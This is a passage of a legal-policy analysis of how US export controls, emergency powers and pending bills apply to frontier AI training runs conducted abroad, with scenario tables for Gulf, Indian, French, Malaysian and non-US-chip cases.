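- Anthropic promised in June to report malicious activity when the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions. That promise does not bind other companies.
- A 2022 law directs the government to require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks on their systems. It is a poor fit for a developer whose model attacks someone else.
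- The accord that AI companies signed in September is voluntary.

A task force's statement cannot create a legal duty, so a company that failed to report would probably break federal law only if some other rule applied to it. The largest American developers may still comply, as OpenAI did when officials asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Some also have separate duties under state laws on frontier AI.

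The statement, as reported, does not distinguish between models in the United States and models abroad. An American company would probably understand it to cover a test model in Abu Dhabi, since that model could submit visa applications from there just as easily. A French or Emirati developer has less reason to respond. Officials would also learn little about training from incident reports, because a company that completes a frontier run without a reportable problem would have nothing to report.

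Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* reports that the task force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due around the beginning of February 2027. The task force will consider possible action by Congress and improvements to reporting under existing law.

### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further than the 2024 reporting proposals. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over information including code, training data and model weights. Companies that deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

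The bill's main prohibition is on deployment in US or foreign commerce, so it could cover a model trained in Abu Dhabi. A foreign developer that wanted American customers would have a strong reason to comply, though the department might not learn about the training run while it was under way. A foreign developer that kept its model out of the American market could probably ignore the programme.

An earlier bipartisan Senate bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of December 2024, would have combined oversight of frontier developers with customer checks by cloud companies. It expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026 and will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both houses, but supporters of mandatory reporting would still have to introduce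 new bills and either win President Trump's signature or override his veto.

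## Which offshore training runs federal law reaches today

The table shows how these rules combine, as of early December 2026, for six training runs, each above 10^26 operations. An answer is settled if the rules are clear and lawyers do not contest it, disputed if lawyers or officials disagree, and untested if the government has a plausible argument that no agency or court has yet applied to such a run.

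| Training run | Do the chips or their use need a licence? | Must anyone tell the government about the run? | Could the government stop it? | Does a federal rule ask about the model's safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American developer at a Saudi or Emirati site | Chips: yes, except for approved parties in the UAE. Run: no. Settled | No published duty. Settled | Future chips: yes, settled. The run: perhaps, by an order to the developer, untested | No. Settled |
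| American developer in India | No. Settled | No. Settled | Perhaps, by an order to the developer. Untested | No. Settled |
| Gulf state's own developer on American chips | As for the American developer in the Gulf. Settled | No published duty. Settled | Future chips: yes, settled. The run: only indirectly, untested | No. Settled |
| French developer on American chips in France | No. Settled | No. Settled | Only indirectly, through future chips or sanctions. Untested | No. Settled |
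| Chinese developer renting 5,000 H100s in Malaysia | Yes. Settled for new chips, disputed for chips already there | Only through a licence application. Same status as the licence | Yes, by refusing the licence. Same status as the licence | No. Settled |
| Any developer using only chips outside US jurisdiction | No. Settled, but which chips qualify is disputed | No. Settled | Only through Americans involved or sanctions. Untested | No. Settled |

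### Safety and reporting

No federal rule in force sets a safety standard for any of these six models or requires anyone to test them. The developers could volunteer for review under Executive Order 14409. BIS could also ask about a model while deciding a licence application, but the Malaysian run is the only one that needs a licence because of who is training the model.

No developer has to report its training run, because BIS never finalised its 2024 proposal to require such reports. The Commerce Department could still send American developers a mandatory survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it. The survey could cover training in Abu Dhabi or India.

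### An American developer at a Gulf site

Advanced chips for Saudi Arabia need a licence, even if they are for an American developer. A Saudi site also cannot avoid order-by-order licensing by seeking advance approval as a data centre. Holland & Knight and the National Law Review list the data centre authorisation among the provisions BIS removed, which indicates that rescinding the diffusion rule did not restore the October 2024 approval scheme.

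In the UAE, whether a chip shipment needs a licence depends on which companies will receive and use the chips. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) approved eight American companies and their subsidiaries in July: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. It also approved G42 and Core42, a related Emirati company. A shipment needs no licence if the final recipient and every end user are approved for advanced chips. Chips for Stargate UAE could therefore arrive without a licence if G42 received them and OpenAI and Oracle were the only other users.

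Anthropic was not on the July list, so it would need a licence or a place on the list to train a model in Abu Dhabi on its own chips. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide a request for approval, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. A licence should be easy to get, because BIS reviews Emirati applications under a presumption of approval, according to Legal 500.

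The outcome is less clear if an unapproved American developer rents chips from G42. The developer would not receive the hardware, but it might count as an end user. In the remote access rule, BIS described a company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power as a "remote end user". BIS wrote this about a different provision, § 744.23(a)(3), and its application to the UAE is untested, but a cautious supplier would assume that the same reasoning applies there.

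Once the chips are in place and the developer is using them as authorised, the training run itself needs no licence. The government would have to target the developer to interrupt it. An "is informed" notice under § 744.6 would be a poor fit for an ordinary commercial model, and an order like the one sent to Anthropic in June would work only if weights held in the Gulf are subject to the EAR.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president a broader power. After declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, he can prohibit people under US jurisdiction from dealing in property in which a foreign person has an interest. This would probably cover an American developer's contract to rent Emirati servers. The president therefore has an argument for stopping an offshore run that he might not have if the developer did the same run in Texas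 on its own servers.

The developer could argue that the threat came from its own model, not from abroad. It could also cite the Act's exemption for informational materials, which helped TikTok win court orders against a ban in 2020. That exemption seems less useful here, because an order against renting computers would restrict a service rather than the exchange of information. No president appears to have used the Act to stop a training run.

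### The Gulf run with one fact changed

The chip rules apply in almost the same way in the UAE if a foreign subsidiary trains the model, because BIS's approval of the eight American companies extends to their subsidiaries. In Saudi Arabia, the licence would have to cover the subsidiary as a recipient.

When a US company trains a model through a foreign subsidiary, the government would have to act mainly on the parent, because the subsidiary is generally not a US person. Unpublished training code that the parent keeps in California is subject to the EAR, so BIS could try to require a licence before the parent sent it to the subsidiary. BIS would still need a basis in the regulations, and it has not tested this approach on a training run.

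If the weights never leave the site, the developer's duties are almost the same, since BIS no longer has a general control on moving them. Keeping them there mainly affects the government's options, because without a copy in California, an order like the one in June would depend on the untested argument that American engineers and code make the weights American in origin. The developer could still sell the model's answers to customers from the site, although whether that is an export has been disputed since the June order.

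If the developer never releases the model, the voluntary review has little practical role, because it is meant to happen before trusted partners receive access. The company could use the model for its own research indefinitely, and no federal rule would require it to disclose that. The chip rules and § 744.6 would still apply, because they do not depend on release.

### An American developer in India

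An American developer can train in India with even less federal involvement than in the Gulf. India is in Country Group A:5, so the destination alone does not trigger a licence requirement for the chips, and the developer needs no permission for the run.

If the same site has large Chinese customers, new chips for the American developer could need a licence too. A developer renting space in a large shared site should therefore ask about the other tenants.

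If the developer chose Malaysia instead of India, its own chips would still need no licence, but the supplier would have to report each month's shipments to BIS by the first business day of the next month. BIS would receive no such report for an Indian site. According to the National Law Review, each report must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

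BIS would have few ways to interfere with the Indian run. The remote access rule gives it a new power to send notices, but only when items present an unacceptable risk of being put to the restricted data centre use. Items at a site with no Chinese customers would seldom present that risk.

The Commerce Secretary could add India to the five countries that need a licence because of diversion risk. That would affect Indian buyers, but the exclusion for companies with an American headquarters or parent would presumably still exempt the developer. BIS would have to write a different rule to restrict American companies there.

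The president's emergency powers could apply if the developer rented from an Indian company. They would be harder to use if the developer owned the site and servers through an American company, although the developer would probably still depend on Indian suppliers of land and electricity. As in the Gulf, this use of the Act is untested.

### A Gulf state's own developer

G42 can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence, but its approval and Core42's expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives other notice. Under the Federal Register text, the two companies must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply for approval in the ordinary way. The text does not define what becoming a US company would involve.

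If G42 reorganised under US law, it would become a US person under § 744.6, and the government could more easily demand its records or give it orders. The condition could therefore increase federal reach over G42's training runs more than any published term of its chip approvals does. If G42 only moved its headquarters, the effect would depend on which of its companies owned the chips and trained the models.

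If the approval lapsed instead, G42 would need new authorisation for later shipments. The rule does not require G42 to stop using chips it already has, which may be enough for a frontier run.

UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, can receive advanced chips without a licence, and this approval has no expiry date. It does not cover state-owned companies, contractors or grantees. An Emirati ministry could therefore train a frontier model on American chips without applying to BIS, as long as it respected the end-use controls. MGX, an Emirati investment company, still needs licences, but BIS has promised to view its applications favourably.

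Humain, in Saudi Arabia, is more restricted because it needs a licence for its chips and must follow unpublished conditions, which might include reporting large training runs.

BIS could remove G42 from the approved list or stop future shipments to any of these developers, but it would normally need the host government's help to stop a run on installed chips. It has less leverage through the American engineers at a Gulf laboratory. An American who knowingly helped train a model for designing missiles would need a licence under § 744.6 in Saudi Arabia, but since the July rule the missile provision no longer applies to the UAE. The rule did not change the provisions on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

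### What the two abandoned rules would have changed in the Gulf

The diffusion rule and BIS's September 2024 reporting proposal were never in force together. If both had applied, an American developer and a Gulf developer would have faced very different duties. The table assumes that each developer had approved data centre status and was training a closed model covered by the 2025 weight control.

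| Question | American developer at a Gulf site | Gulf state's own developer |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for the chips or their use | No licence for each shipment, but no more than 7% of its computing power in one Gulf country. BIS permission for the run | No licence for each shipment, but a ceiling for each company. BIS permission for the run |
| Telling the government | Report on the run to BIS, with chip accounts twice a year | No report on the run beyond the request for permission, with chip accounts twice a year |
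| Stopping the run | BIS could refuse permission | BIS could refuse permission |
| Safety | The developer would report its test results, but need not meet a standard | No requirement |

Besides the security measures and ceilings, BIS required approved companies to report to it on their chips on 1 February and 1 August each year. They also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips from Macau or the D:5 countries, which would have prevented a Gulf operator from relying on Huawei hardware for part of its supply. A Gulf company could qualify for national status only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and BIS could withdraw the status if either government ended that arrangement.

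Together, the two rules would have given BIS both an American developer's safety test results and the power to refuse a training run. Neither would have done so alone, and no rule does now. But developers get the most useful results during or after training, so the results of one run would mainly have informed BIS's decision about the next.

The permission requirement also had a gap. An approved company needed BIS's consent to train a covered model outside the partner countries, or to rent computing power to a company from outside those countries for that purpose. If an approved Emirati operator had rented chips in Abu Dhabi to an American developer without approved status, the training run might have escaped the requirement. Under a literal reading, the operator would not have been training the model, and its customer would have come from a partner country. The developer would still have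 had to report the run under the 2024 proposal.

### A French developer at home

A French developer with no Chinese parent can buy American chips for a French data centre without a licence, and nobody has to tell BIS what it trains on them. The EU's AI Act, however, requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

BIS could still make future runs harder through the Entity List or a notice to the supplier, and the president could sanction the company and forbid Americans to deal with it. None of these steps would stop the servers in France. Delaying a single model would also hardly be worth a dispute with an allied government, so this power is more useful as a threat than as a way to stop training.

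The answer would be less clear if the French developer sold its model in China. If it rented its chips, its cloud operator might need a licence for the Chinese customers' indirect access to them. If it owned the data centre, there would be no separate remote customer of the kind BIS described. Whether the words "to or for" in § 744.24 would still cover the developer's own use of its chips is untested.

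### A Chinese developer renting in Malaysia

The Chinese developer's 5,000 H100s have an aggregate TPP of 79.2 million, more than six times the threshold in § 744.24. Using 758 H100s would be enough to exceed that threshold. The Malaysian operator therefore needs a licence to serve the developer, unless BIS has already authorised the arrangement. The supplier also needs a licence to send new chips to the site, both because Malaysia is on the diversion list and because the customer is Chinese. If the developer uses more than half of the site, BIS would argue that § 744.23(a)(3) required a licence even before November.

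These chips would be slow for a frontier run, needing about 26 months to perform 10^26 operations at 30% of peak speed. A more realistic 90-day run would reach about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and § 744.24 would apply to it in the same way.

BIS's power to stop the run depends on when the chips and the customer arrived:

- If the supplier has not yet delivered the chips, BIS can refuse the licence. This is settled.
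- If the chips were already in Malaysia and the operator now wants to accept the customer, BIS also requires a licence, but its authority to do so is disputed.
- If the developer was already renting the chips before 19 November, the operator has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS's authority is weakest here.

A 26-month run that began on 1 September 2026 would be about a fifth complete at the February deadline. The operator would have to choose between ending the rental and risking its supply of American chips. BIS also said that foreigners involved in evasion could face Entity List designation or temporary export prohibitions. These threats would matter most to an operator that planned to keep buying from Nvidia.

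From the licence application, BIS would learn who the customer was and how much computing power it wanted, but not necessarily how large the training run was or what the model could do.

Some of the answers differ between Southeast Asian countries. The Philippines is not on the diversion list or in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, so chips for an ordinary Philippine customer need no licence. But § 744.24 would apply there once the operator knew that the Chinese customer would exceed the threshold.

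### Chips outside US jurisdiction

The chip rules do not apply, however large the training run, if a developer uses only chips that were made without the listed US technology, software or equipment and that do not contain enough controlled American parts to fall under the EAR. It is less clear whether a developer can find enough such chips. BIS presumes that Huawei's Ascend chips were made with American tools and are subject to the EAR.

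A Brazilian developer that trains a model on Ascend chips may violate General Prohibition 10 if the presumption is right. Federal law would then reach the computing itself, which it does not do for the French developer's Nvidia cluster. To rebut the presumption, the Brazilian developer would probably need evidence from Huawei or its manufacturing partners, which have little reason to let BIS examine their production.

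The developer's nationality then matters more. Section 744.6 would still restrict an American developer, whatever chips it used, and the president could try to prohibit the developer from dealing with a foreign data centre.

If a foreign developer has no American staff, investors or suppliers, the government's main remaining tools would be sanctions and control over access to the US market. Such a developer may already have planned to operate despite both.
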